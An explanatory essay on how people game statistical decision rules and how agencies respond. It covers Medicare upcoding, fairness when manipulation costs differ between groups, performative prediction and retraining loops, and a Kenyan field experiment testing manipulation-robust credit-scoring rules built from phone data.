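Many agencies respond to gaming by removing the gamed input. Medicare is the American public health insurance scheme, mainly for older people. Under a programme called Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to cover people on Medicare, and it pays more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses. Insurers can therefore raise their income by recording more diagnoses or more severe ones, which is called *upcoding*. A government advisory commission projected that upcoding would cost $40 billion in 2025. The agency that runs Medicare has dropped some of the diagnoses most prone to upcoding, including angina and a form of malnutrition, from its payment formula.

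Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, found that dropping an input only because people can game it is generally not the best choice, and that giving it less weight can work better. In their model, the cost of gaming rises with the square of the change in the input, so insurers inflate an input in proportion to its weight. If the government halves the weight, insurers inflate the input half as much and earn half as much for each unit of inflation, so the overpayment falls to a quarter.

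Suppose a single input, at full weight, would predict costs as well as possible if nobody gamed it, but gaming at that weight adds an error of 1. Suppose the information lost by dropping the input would also add an error of 1. If the government instead gives the input half the weight, the lost information adds 0.25 and gaming adds about 0.06, for a total of about 0.31.

The government can drop an input that insurers game and lose little information if another input is harder to game and carries much of the same information. Kaur and colleagues found that the choice also depends on whether the remaining inputs are about equally easy to game. They studied *ridge regression*, a standard method that shrinks all the weights using a single setting. When some inputs are much easier to game than others, no setting suits them all, and dropping the easiest one to game may be better than keeping it.

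Kaur and colleagues tested their method on 5,000 simulated Medicare members and simulated insurers that upcode. Other researchers had proposed dropping the ten groups of diagnoses that contributed most to heavier coding, six of which occurred in the simulated data. The method kept 25 of the 30 conditions that occurred, including all six. Its error after upcoding was about 40 per cent lower than that of ridge regression on all 30, and it also did better than dropping the groups. The simulated insurers followed the model's assumptions exactly and all had the same, known costs, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to Medicare. The reason for the improvement, that smaller weights attract less gaming, should apply more widely.

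This is consistent with Hardt and colleagues' theorem on separable costs, in which an input that people can change for free gets no weight, because the case for keeping an input depends on gaming having a cost. A yes-or-no decision also differs from a payment that rises with every diagnosis, since a family either hides its refrigerator or doesn't. Smaller weights still help. If a refrigerator counted for 5 points instead of 10 on the invented scorecard, only families scoring 30 to 34 could qualify by hiding it, instead of those scoring 30 to 39.

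### When one group pays twice as much

Suppose the agency in the threshold example, where all effort is gaming, serves a town and a village, each with 100 applicants whose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The cost of raising a score by *d* points is still *d*/20 in the town, but it is *d*/10 in the village because people there travel further and lose more working time. Villagers can therefore raise their scores by only 10 points before the cost exceeds the value of acceptance. At a threshold of 70, the agency refuses villagers with true scores between 50 and 60, a fifth of all qualified villagers, while accepting people from the town with the same true scores.

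| Threshold | Unqualified town applicants accepted | Qualified villagers refused | Social burden, town | Social burden, village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 65 | 5 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 70 | 0 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The agency makes ten mistakes at every threshold from 60 to 70, so if it only counts mistakes, it has no reason to prefer one threshold to another. But the choice matters a great deal to the villagers. At 60, the agency refuses nobody who qualifies, and the villagers bear a quarter of the burden they would at 70. A threshold of 60 therefore seems better unless accepting unqualified people is especially harmful.

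Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, proved that this pattern is general. If changing inputs costs one group more than another and the agency must apply one rule to everyone, any sensible rule will accept some unqualified people from the group with lower costs, refuse some qualified people from the group with higher costs, or both. The agency could avoid every mistake by setting a threshold of 70 for the town and 60 for the village, but Hu and colleagues point out that decision-makers can rarely treat groups differently, especially when the law protects the characteristic that divides them. They count how much an expense matters to the person paying it as part of the cost, so a $50 fee is a higher cost for a poor applicant than for a rich one.

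Milli and colleagues proved that the gap in social burden between such groups widens as the threshold rises. In the table, it grows from 0.05 to 0.20. The gap also widens if the groups have equal costs but the qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores. They found this pattern in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, in which Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. The researchers had to assume the cost of raising a score.

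One common fairness test requires a rule to accept the same share of each group. Keswani and Celis showed that a rule can pass this test and still leave one group with higher costs. Based on original scores, a threshold of 70 accepts 30 per cent of both the town and the village, but a villager who scores 65 has to pay twice as much to reach it as a townsperson with the same score.

### Paying for people's effort

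Hu and colleagues proved that paying part of the villagers' costs, an obvious remedy, can make both groups worse off, because the agency may respond by raising its threshold.

This can happen in the town and village. Suppose the agency starts with a threshold of 60 and then offers to pay half of each villager's costs. Both groups now pay *d*/20, so the agency can make every decision correctly by raising the threshold to 70. A villager with a score of 55 used to pay 0.5 to get in and now pays 0.75, even with the subsidy. A villager with a score of 65 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.25. No villager gains. In the town, ten unqualified people lose their places, and qualified people with scores below 70 pay more. Only the agency is better off, though it has to pay for the subsidy.

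In Hu and colleagues' example, costs rise less steeply at higher scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agency's best threshold without a subsidy is about 0.40, which classifies everyone in the poorer group correctly. If the agency can offer a subsidy, its best plan is to pay about 44 per cent of that group's costs and raise the threshold to about 0.55. Some qualified members of the poorer group are then rejected, and nobody in either group is better off. Hu and colleagues also found cases in which the agency and both groups would be better off if nobody could change their inputs.

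The agency could have avoided the harm by starting at 70 and staying there. The same subsidy would then have let in the ten qualified villagers it was refusing and lowered costs for other villagers. Hu and colleagues therefore advise an agency that offers a subsidy to leave its decision rule unchanged. If the agency starts at 60, however, following this advice lets in ten unqualified villagers because their effort is half-price, just as ten unqualified people already get in from the town. The agency would then treat the two groups equally but make twice as many mistakes.

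Hu and colleagues' subsidy pays for gaming, whereas *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models one that pays only for real improvement and leaves the cost of gaming unchanged. Under some assumptions about costs, a larger subsidy benefits the decision-maker, and once it is large enough, further increases narrow the gap between groups in how many people choose improvement. A lender could apply this by paying for debt counselling but not for credit-repair services. It would first have to know which of the two makes people more likely to repay, which is the causal problem that Miller and colleagues describe.

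### A fixed number of places

So far the agency has been able to accept everyone who reached the threshold. Universities, employers and grant programmes often have a fixed number of places, so the threshold rises until only that many people reach it.

Suppose the agency has 100 places for the 200 applicants from the town and the village. If nobody gamed the rule, the threshold would be 50 and each group would get 50 places. With gaming, the threshold rises to 65. The town gets 55 places and the village 45, so five unqualified people from the town hold places that would otherwise have gone to qualified villagers. A subsidy that halves the villagers' costs raises the threshold to 70 and gives each group 50 places again. Villagers with scores between 50 and 60 gain from the subsidy, but those with scores between 60 and 70 pay more than before.

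At that point the same 100 people get in as would have if nobody had gamed the rule, but 40 of them had to raise their scores, at an average cost, including the part the subsidy covers, of three-quarters of the value of a place. If the effort were real improvement, the people who get in would be better qualified, but there would still be only 100 places.

*Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) models what happens when such a competition repeats. In each round, the decision-maker accepts a fixed share of candidates, and the typical profile of those accepted determines how much weight each input gets. Refused candidates learn which changes would raise their scores, make some of them, and apply again. As they improve, the threshold rises. The effort needed to reach it grows with the square of the distance, so a candidate who starts twice as far behind needs four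 times the effort. Early gaps between candidates therefore persist, and the first people accepted also determine what everyone else has to become good at.

Yang and Zhu's theoretical model uses no data on real candidates, but it shows a problem with the advice institutions give to people they refuse. Suppose a university tells each refused applicant that five more points would have been enough. If only one applicant acts on this, they will probably get in next year. If most of them do, the threshold will rise, and many will be refused again with scores that would have got them in the year before.

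## Performative prediction: when the rule changes the data it learns from

The agencies in the threshold examples worked out in advance how people would respond. Many real agencies simply fit a model to past records, use it for a while, and fit it again when it starts to go wrong. By then the newest records come from people who have adapted to the old model.

*Performative prediction* is prediction in which using the model changes the data that the model predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave machine learning a mathematical framework for it in *Performative Prediction*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so become inaccurate.

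In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. This can be shown on a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome it causes up the side. The curve of outcomes runs from the left edge to the right edge, so if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

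### Data that depends on the model

Ordinary machine learning assumes that all records come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a *distribution map*, *D(θ)*. Here *θ* is the model's settings, such as the points on a scorecard, and *D(θ)* is the distribution of inputs and outcomes in the population once the agency uses that model. A scorecard that gives 10 points for a refrigerator and one that gives none would produce different records from the same villages.

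The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the data that results from its use. In symbols, *PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)]*, where *z* is one person's record drawn from *D(θ)* and the *loss* *ℓ* measures the error on that record.

A model can be the best in two ways. It is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data its own use produces, so that retraining on that data gives the same model back. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk when each is judged on the data its own use produces. If using a model didn't change the data, the two would be the same. An agency can check stability by using a model, collecting new records and retraining, but this doesn't test optimality because the records don't show how people would have responded to a different model.

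### A coin whose odds depend on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each person has an input *X*, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The outcome *Y* is 1 with probability *1/2 + μX + εθX*, and otherwise 0. The model forecasts a probability of *1/2 + θX*, and the loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The number *μ* measures how strongly the input is related to the outcome apart from any effect of the forecast, and *ε* measures how strongly the forecast shifts the outcome in the direction it predicts.

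Suppose *μ* is 0.2, *ε* is 0.25, and the agency starts with *θ* = 0, a forecast of 50 per cent for everyone. The true chance for people with *X* = +1 is 70 per cent, so the agency retrains and sets *θ* to 0.2. But a forecast of 70 per cent raises their true chance to 75 per cent. Further retraining sets *θ* to 0.25, then 0.2625, and it converges to *μ/(1 − ε)*, or about 0.267. The optimal *θ* is *μ/(1 − 2ε)*, or 0.4.

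| Model | *θ* | Forecast when *X* = +1 | True chance when *X* = +1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| After one retraining | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right. The optimal model's forecasts are wrong by ten percentage points for everyone, but it still has the lower risk, partly because it makes people more predictable. Even someone who knows the true chance can't know the outcome, and the error this leaves is 0.179 when the chance is 76.7 per cent but only 0.16 when it is 80 per cent. The optimal model's exaggerated forecast adds 0.01, for a total of 0.17.

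Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which is fitting people as they are, from *steering*, which is changing them so that the model fits better. Suppose the agency switches from the stable model to the optimal one. Its error on the existing data rises by 0.018, so the switch gains nothing from learning. The switch then changes people's outcomes, which lowers the error by 0.027.

Suppose *Y* = 1 means defaulting on a loan, and the lender charges more interest when the forecast is higher. Before anyone was scored, 70 of every 100 people with *X* = +1 would have defaulted. Under the optimal model 80 do, and the extra ten default because of their scores. In the other group ten fewer default, so the overall default rate doesn't change, but the lender's forecasts become more accurate. A lender could choose a loss that counts money instead of accuracy, but ordinary measures of loss would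 still leave out the harm a default does to the borrower.

Suppose instead that *μ* is 0, so that the input has no predictive value and the two groups are identical before any forecast is made, and that *ε* is 0.6. The stable model then forecasts a 50 per cent chance of default for everyone. That forecast is exactly right, yet the model has the highest performative risk of any, 0.25. The optimal model forecasts certain default for one group and certain repayment for the other. Their true chances of default become 80 and 20 per cent, and the risk falls to 0.20.

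This pattern also occurs outside the coin example. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that this can happen even when a model's forecasts are right on average for every kind of person at every score. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic take their result as a reason to aim for the optimum, but people who receive the scores have reason to disagree, at least when the forecast causes the outcome. In the example with identical groups, the model with the highest performative risk is the only one that gives true forecasts and the only one that leaves the groups alike.

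### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if *ε < γ/β*. Here *ε* bounds how much the data shift when the model changes, *β* bounds how much the gradient of the loss shifts when the data change, and *γ* is the minimum curvature of the loss in the model's parameters.

The *sensitivity* of the data, *ε*, is how far people's records move when the model changes by one unit, measured as the average shift needed to turn the old records into the new ones. The *strong convexity* of the loss, *γ*, is how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one for a given set of records. If the error is pictured as a bowl with the best model at the bottom, *γ* is the bowl's least curvature. When the bowl is shallow, a small change in the records can move the bottom a long way. The *smoothness* of the loss, *β*, limits how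 much a change in a record can change its pull on the model during training. When *β* is small, slightly altered records pull the model in almost the same direction as before.

The proof tracks how a change in one model affects the next. If the agency changes the model by a distance *d*, the records move by at most *εd*. The total pull on the model then changes by at most *βεd*, and in a bowl with curvature *γ* the best model moves by at most *βεd/γ*. If *εβ/γ* is below 1, each change is smaller than the one before, and the sequence converges to a single stable model from any starting point. In the coin example, where only outcomes move, *γ* and *β* are both 2, and the gap to the stable model shrinks to a quarter of its size each round, from 0.267 to 0.067, 0.017 and then 0.004.

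Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining may never settle if any one of the three conditions fails. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out that even when retraining settles, it can settle on the model with the highest performative risk if *ε* is between *γ/(2β)* and *γ/β*. The coin with identical groups falls in this range. Starting from *θ* = 0.5, retraining gives 0.3, 0.18 and 0.108 on the way to zero, and the performative risk rises at every step.

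Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on simulated gaming of credit scores. A simulated bank predicted defaults from public loan records on the data competition site Kaggle, using logistic regression, a standard method that weights each input and adds them up. Applicants could change some of their inputs, including their credit card balance and number of open credit lines, but the simulation penalized each change in proportion to the square of its size. The changes had no effect on whether applicants would default, so all of them were gaming. The bank retrained its model after every wave of changes. The model settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly to it, but did not settle when they responded very strongly.

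The result agrees with the theorem, but the simulation shares many of the theorem's assumptions. Simulated applicants gained a little from every improvement in their score, so all of them shifted their inputs by the same amount, including people with no chance of a loan and people certain to get one. Real applicants have the most reason to act when they are just short of a threshold. The simulated applicants also responded to the bank's exact weights. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes this as unrealistic in most settings, because institutions usually keep the model private and people see only its decisions.

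### Retraining after each wave of gaming

The theorem does not cover an agency that retrains a threshold by counting its mistakes, because the graph of that count is not bowl-shaped. In the earlier threshold example, people qualify at 50 and will raise their scores by up to 20 points to get in. Suppose the agency ignores gaming, starts with a threshold of 50, and learns at the end of each year which applicants really qualified.

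In the first year, everyone who started between 30 and 50 presents a score of 50. The records show that people at 50 don't qualify and people above 50 do, so the agency raises the threshold to 51. In the second year, the people at 51 started between 31 and 51. Only one in 20 of them qualifies, so the agency raises the threshold to 52. The threshold keeps rising until it reaches 60, the lowest Nash equilibrium in the earlier example, where a further increase no longer seems to help.

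After ten years of retraining, the agency still makes ten mistakes per 100 applicants that a threshold of 70 would avoid. It has settled on a threshold that performs poorly by its own measure, though qualified applicants bear only a quarter of the burden they would bear at 70.

An agency that starts at 70 can also go wrong. Everyone who started between 50 and 70 has climbed to 70, so the records contain nobody in between, and a threshold of 51 would have sorted the same people equally well. The records don't show why a threshold of 70 works, and an agency that doesn't know may lower it to be lenient. Next year the unqualified climb to 51, and the slow rise begins again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it produces never contradicts it.

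Sometimes no stable model exists. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. Suppose a student has a 40 per cent chance of graduating without help and 70 per cent with it, and the school helps anyone whose forecast is below 50. If the model forecasts 40 per cent, the student gets help and the chance rises to 70. The retrained model forecasts 70 per cent, the help stops, and the chance falls back to 40. No forecast can be correct, because the student's chance of graduating drops from 70 to 40 per cent once the forecast reaches 50. Simon's argument excludes jumps of this kind.

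Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, argue that such jumps are normal and occur whenever people act on a threshold, as doctors do when they treat patients above a certain risk. They call the assumption that predictions influence data only weakly and smoothly "patently false in practice". Even when a stable model exists, finding one can be computationally intractable if the influence is strong.

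Their solution is to let the institution choose at random among several models. Some mixture is always stable, meaning that no single model would do better on the records the whole mixture produces. The school could forecast just under 50 per cent and give help a third of the time, and forecast exactly 50 per cent and give no help the rest of the time. Half of the students would then graduate, as forecast. But two identical students could be treated differently by chance. The example also shows that stability has little to do with the school's purpose, since a school that wanted students to graduate would help all of them and accept a forecast that was always too low.

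### Changes that are not gaming

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. Its distribution map describes the data that result when each person chooses their best response to the rule and true outcomes stay the same. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic note that the performatively optimal model is then the decision-maker's best rule once people's responses are taken into account.

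Performative prediction makes assumptions about the population instead of the individual. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, its main difference from models of individual behavior is that it assumes people's inputs shift smoothly and doesn't model what they want. An agency therefore needs to know only how far its records move, not how much a family fears getting caught with a hidden refrigerator. But performative risk leaves out the social burden when it measures only errors.

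The framework also covers cases in which nobody games anything. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works and distinguishes self-fulfilling from self-negating loops. In a self-fulfilling loop, a bank that charges a supposedly risky borrower more interest can cause the default it predicted. Doctors who expect a patient to die may withdraw treatment, and the death is then recorded as a correct forecast. In a self-negating loop, a hospital that forecasts a readmission may prevent it with a follow-up visit, and a navigation system that recommends an empty road may fill it with cars. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies cases in which the prediction a person receives changes their outcome but not their inputs.

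A lender that retrains its model can easily confuse these loops with gaming. Card balances predict default less well if applicants pay down their credit cards for a week before applying, but better if borrowers with high balances pay more interest and default because of it. Both can happen in the same year, and their effects on the weight the retrained model gives to card balances could cancel out. The lender would then see little change in the model and conclude that nothing was wrong.

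A lender can respond to gaming by giving the input less weight, but the second problem calls for lower interest rates. A lender can't use records from a single model to separate the two effects of a high balance, because everyone with that balance got the same forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as a lack of coverage. One solution is to exempt a random group of people from the model's influence and compare their outcomes with everyone else's, but Fybish and Susnjak warn that this raises serious ethical questions where the model is used to decide on medical care.

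Missing outcomes are a further problem. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its next model is trained only on approved applicants, and the lender never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. The agency that moved gradually from 50 to 60 could see everyone's outcome, which few real agencies can do.

### What nobody has measured

Nearly all of this theory depends on the distribution map *D(θ)*, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has collected one from real deployments. Each deployment shows how the population responds to only one model. The results also apply only to that type of model, so an agency that later changed its formula might have to start again. Trying out models on people can also be expensive or unethical. Researchers therefore usually take a real dataset and add an invented rule for how people respond, as Perdomo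 and colleagues did with the loan records. Fybish and Susnjak call for studies that compare the proposed methods in real cases.

The basic framework also assumes that people finish adapting before the agency collects its data. Drivers adapt to a navigation system within hours, but loan applicants may take years to learn what a lender rewards, and the lender may wait years more to see who defaults. An agency that retrains too early uses data on people who are still adapting. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no practical solution when the data has to come from real deployments.

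Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic propose estimating the distribution map first, then choosing the model that does best on the estimate. This requires much less data when the response has a simple form, such as a shift in proportion to the model's weights. But to make the estimate, an agency has to use deliberately varied models on real people, including some it expects to be worse.

Farina and Perdomo study how few deployments an institution needs if it only wants a stable mixture. With their method, the number grows roughly in proportion to the number of settings in the model, and only slowly with the precision required. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high precision is required. That many deployments may be practical for a social media platform, which they suppose could deploy a few dozen models a year. But a government that revises its scorecard every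 five years would need a century to test 20 versions one after another. It is faster to test different rules on different people at the same time, as researchers did in a field experiment in Kenya.

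## A field experiment in Kenya: a scoring rule designed to withstand gaming

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) paid volunteers to change one phone habit at a time and estimated from the responses how hard each habit is to change. This let them calculate a rule that takes that difficulty into account without having to try out dozens of complete rules on people. They then paid people by this rule and by an ordinary one and compared the two rules' mistakes. They know of no earlier study that had built such a rule from data and tested it on people who stood to gain by gaming it.

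### An app that imitates a lender

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that record how they use their phones, and lenders turn these records into credit scores. In 2018 about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had a loan of this kind outstanding. Borrowers know that their phone use affects how much they can borrow, and some exploit this. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for months, worked out the formula, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

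Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so their app, Smart Sensing, gave people money instead. With the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. The app ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 facts about each person's week, including calls, texts, battery level and the apps they opened. Every Wednesday it offered each participant a "challenge". The challenge ran until the following Tuesday, and participants received the money a day later.

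In the first 19 weeks, some challenges paid a flat amount and required nothing, which gave the researchers a record of how people normally used their phones. Others paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. In the last eight weeks, between November 2019 and January 2020, the challenges worked more like a lender's score. The app estimated a characteristic of each person, such as income, from their phone use and paid more for higher estimates.

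### What it costs to send a text

In the simple weeks, the app paid people for a randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate. Most rates were rewards and a few were penalties. Because the rates were assigned at random, they caused any consistent difference in behaviour between people on different rates.

To turn these differences into gaming costs, the researchers assumed that moving a behaviour by *d* units from its normal level costs a person *½cd²*, and they estimated *c* for each behaviour. If the app pays *b* cents a unit, the person earns *bd* and does best by choosing *d = b/c*. A behaviour that moves a lot for a small payment therefore has a low *c*.

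| Behaviour | *c* | Extra actions a week if each pays 1 cent | Cost to the person of 10 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 | 2 cents |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 | 2 cents |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 | 24 cents |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 1 | 56 cents |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 | $3.02 |

Receiving a call has about 32 times the *c* of sending a text. This makes sense, since anyone can send a text in seconds, while an incoming call requires someone else to ring. But receiving a text has almost as low a *c* as sending one, perhaps because a friend who gets a text usually replies.

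The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists 64 behaviours, some with enormous estimated costs. Spending one more percentage point of one's time within half a kilometre of the Busara office, for example, has a cost of about 184 billion. Such a number means only that payment produced no measurable response, because the method pushes a cost upwards when the data are weak. A cost per text also cannot be compared directly with a cost per second of average call length, because the units differ.

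Paying for one behaviour sometimes changed another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people also sent about four more texts for every cent offered, possibly to ask friends to ring them. A scoring rule could account for such links, but the researchers could not measure most of them precisely enough, so they set them all to zero.

Some people found gaming much easier than others. Participants who rated their own technology skills as advanced found it only about 9 per cent easier, and most of the variation was unexplained by the characteristics the researchers recorded. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behaviour twice as easily as someone at the 10th. The published estimates of how hard gaming was for each person vary only with technology skills and this unexplained part, so they can't be used to tell whether poorer participants found gaming harder.

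### From costs to a rule

Both rules in the experiment are weighted sums of behaviours, plus a constant. With one behaviour *x*, the payment is *α + βx*, where *β* is the weight and *α* is the constant. The researchers know the payment *y* that each person in the training data ought to get. An ordinary rule chooses *α* and *β* to minimise the average of *[y − α − βx]²*, using *x* from the weeks when nobody had a reason to change it.

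The *strategy-robust* rule minimises the same average, but uses the behaviour expected once people respond to the weight *β*. A person with gaming ability *γ* (1 for a typical person) will move from *x* to *x + γβ/c*, so the researchers minimise the average of *[y − α − β(x + γβ/c)]²*. They take *x* from the flat-payment weeks and *c* from the weeks with random rates, and they estimate the spread of *γ* from how much more or less each participant responded than expected. The weight now appears twice because raising it makes the input count for more and also gives people more reason to change the input.

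Gaming makes predictions less accurate only when people differ in their ability to game, because a high payment may then go to someone who is merely good at gaming. If everyone had the same ability, each person's payment would rise by the same amount, and the agency could cancel the rise by lowering the constant, though people would still have wasted their effort. Gaming raises a person's payment by *γβ²/c*, so cutting the weight to a fifth cuts the distortion to a twenty-fifth, as with Kaur and colleagues' upcoded diagnoses.

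Differences in people's ability to game a rule can also make it more accurate, if the people it is meant to identify find gaming easy. In one of the researchers' simulations, their gaming cut the ordinary rule's squared error from 24.6 to 20.5, and the robust rule's error was 10.4. When the people the rule was meant to identify found gaming harder, the ordinary rule's error rose to 80.1 and the robust rule's was 29.5. A poverty programme probably faces the second case, if poor families have less time and technical knowledge.

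The researchers applied LASSO, a standard penalty that drops weak inputs, to both kinds of rule and set it so that no rule used more than three inputs. This let participants read the whole rule on a small phone screen.

### The income rule

The challenge that rewarded people for seeming to earn a lot shows how the two rules differ. The ideal payment rose in proportion to a person's actual income, up to $10 for someone at the 90th percentile. The appendix gives the weights the researchers calculated after the experiment, with their final cost estimates.

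| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cents per text sent | −0.499 | −0.101 |
| Cents per text received | +0.141 | 0 |
| Cents per evening text, sent or received | 0 | −0.120 |
| Cents per call made | +0.657 | +0.531 |
| Constant, in cents | 296 | 302 |
| Predicted error without gaming | $3.57 | $3.58 |
| Predicted error once people know the rule | $3.88 | $3.59 |

The error is the square root of the average squared gap between the payment a person gets and the payment they should get. High earners sent fewer texts and made more calls, so the ordinary rule deducts half a cent for each text sent. The robust rule cuts that deduction by four-fifths but keeps most of the weight on calls, which are harder to change. Its error is about one cent higher when nobody games the rule, but it avoids nearly all of the 30-cent increase in error predicted when people do.

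The predicted loss depends on very few people. Someone of typical ability would respond to the ordinary rule by sending about 14 fewer texts, receiving about four more and making one more call, which would raise their payment by about 9 cents. Shifts of that size can't add 30 cents to the error, so almost all of the increase must come from a small minority whom the model treats as many times better at gaming than everyone else. The formula also lets those people change their behavior by impossible amounts. Somebody with 20 times the typical ability would send 285 fewer texts a week, but the researchers put a typical week's total at 55. The ordinary rule would therefore probably do less badly than predicted.

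Neither rule was good at identifying high earners. Ten phone behaviours together explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in participants' incomes. Paying everyone the same amount would have produced an error of roughly $3.62. The ordinary rule, once gamed, would have done worse than that, and the robust rule only slightly better. The researchers attributed the weak predictions to observing a small, fairly similar group of people for a short time. The experiment is therefore better evidence about gaming than about how well phone data measures income.

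Dropping the inputs that are easy to game would have done almost as well as the robust rule here. When the researchers limited the ordinary method to the half of the behaviours that were hardest to change, the predicted error was $3.60 whether or not people knew the rule. In the rule for intelligence, dropping inputs gave no improvement, and the robust rule was better by a cent or two. An agency that wants to drop inputs also has to know which ones people can change easily, and it may guess wrong without an experiment. In simulations, repeatedly retraining the ordinary rule came close to matching the robust one after about four rounds and then got worse.

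### Paying people by both rules

In the final weeks, the researchers randomly assigned people a target and a scoring rule, which was either ordinary or robust and either hidden or disclosed. People with a hidden rule saw only the target and the maximum payment, while those with a disclosed rule saw the formula in words and a calculator with sliders for working out their earnings.

The researchers could not pause the experiment while they refined their estimates, so they paid people by slightly different rules from those in the table above. The weight on texts sent was −0.395 in the ordinary income rule and −0.107 in the robust one. The experiment had eight targets in all, including intelligence (measured by a standard puzzle test), marital status and technology skills.

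| Error when paid out | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Income, ordinary rule | $3.55 | $3.68 |
| Income, robust rule | $3.53 | $3.48 |
| All targets, ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| All targets, robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

The income results are in the expected direction, but they come from only 90 and 74 weekly observations of people who saw the two disclosed rules, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Across all targets, when people knew the rule, the robust rule's error was 11 per cent lower than the ordinary rule's. Chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 2 per cent of the time.

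People who had to guess the income rule sent about 12 more texts than usual and made about five fewer calls, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. People who knew it sent about 17 fewer texts and made 14 more calls. None of these changes is clearly distinguishable from ordinary week-to-week variation. Across all the targets, behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 38 per cent of cases when the rules were hidden and 75 per cent when they were disclosed.

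Björkegren and colleagues use the pooled errors to calculate how much disclosing a rule increases error. Disclosing the ordinary rules raised their error by 23 per cent. The disclosed robust rules had an error 9.3 per cent higher than the hidden ordinary rules. That increase is 59 per cent smaller than the one from disclosing the ordinary rules. The robust rules did about 11 per cent worse when disclosed than when hidden.

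These figures differ between versions of the paper. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reported losses of 23 per cent for ordinary rules and about 8 per cent for robust ones. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reported 17 and 6 per cent. The latest figures come from error values that the 2026 appendix repeats. Ordinary rules lost more than twice as much as robust ones in every version, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. The 59 per cent estimate has a standard error of nearly 19 percentage points.

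Some participants had already practised in the simple weeks, when the app paid them for behaviours that later appeared in a rule. In an appendix check, the disclosed robust rules still had a lower error than the disclosed ordinary ones among the other participants ($4.11 against $4.68). But the ordinary rules had an even higher error when hidden ($5.12), so disclosure does not appear to have made them less accurate in this group, though the $5.12 is a very uncertain estimate. The evidence that the robust rule has an advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence that disclosure increases error.

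The model predicted the error of the robust rules well but overestimated that of the ordinary rules. For the disclosed robust rules, it predicted an error of $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. For the disclosed ordinary rules, it predicted $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. An overestimate like this is expected when the formula treats a few people as impossibly good at gaming. The researchers conclude that their method works by avoiding weights that encourage heavy gaming, and that an agency may be able to do the same without knowing precisely how hard each input is to game.

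### How far the result carries

The average weekly payment under a disclosed rule was just under $4, close to the $4.80 of a typical Kenyan phone loan at the time, and nobody could earn more than $10. A family applying for a benefit that lasts for years has far more to gain, and would accept trouble and expense that nobody would accept for $4. Within the experiment's range, responses grew roughly in proportion to the reward, as assumed, except that people responded less to penalties than to rewards, but nobody has tested this assumption for rewards a hundred times larger.

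Each challenge lasted a week, which gave people little time to swap tips or find clever methods. The researchers also never gave anyone a hidden rule for a target after disclosing a rule for the same target, so people couldn't apply what they had learned. This design keeps the comparison clean but overstates the benefit of secrecy, because people do learn about a lender's hidden rule over the years.

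The participants were volunteers who owned smartphones and could travel to an office in Nairobi. The app invited them to change their behaviour, so a participant who stopped texting for a week had no reason to fear getting caught, and the measured costs of gaming don't include that fear. Participants also kept their payments, whereas someone who games their way to a larger loan has to repay it.

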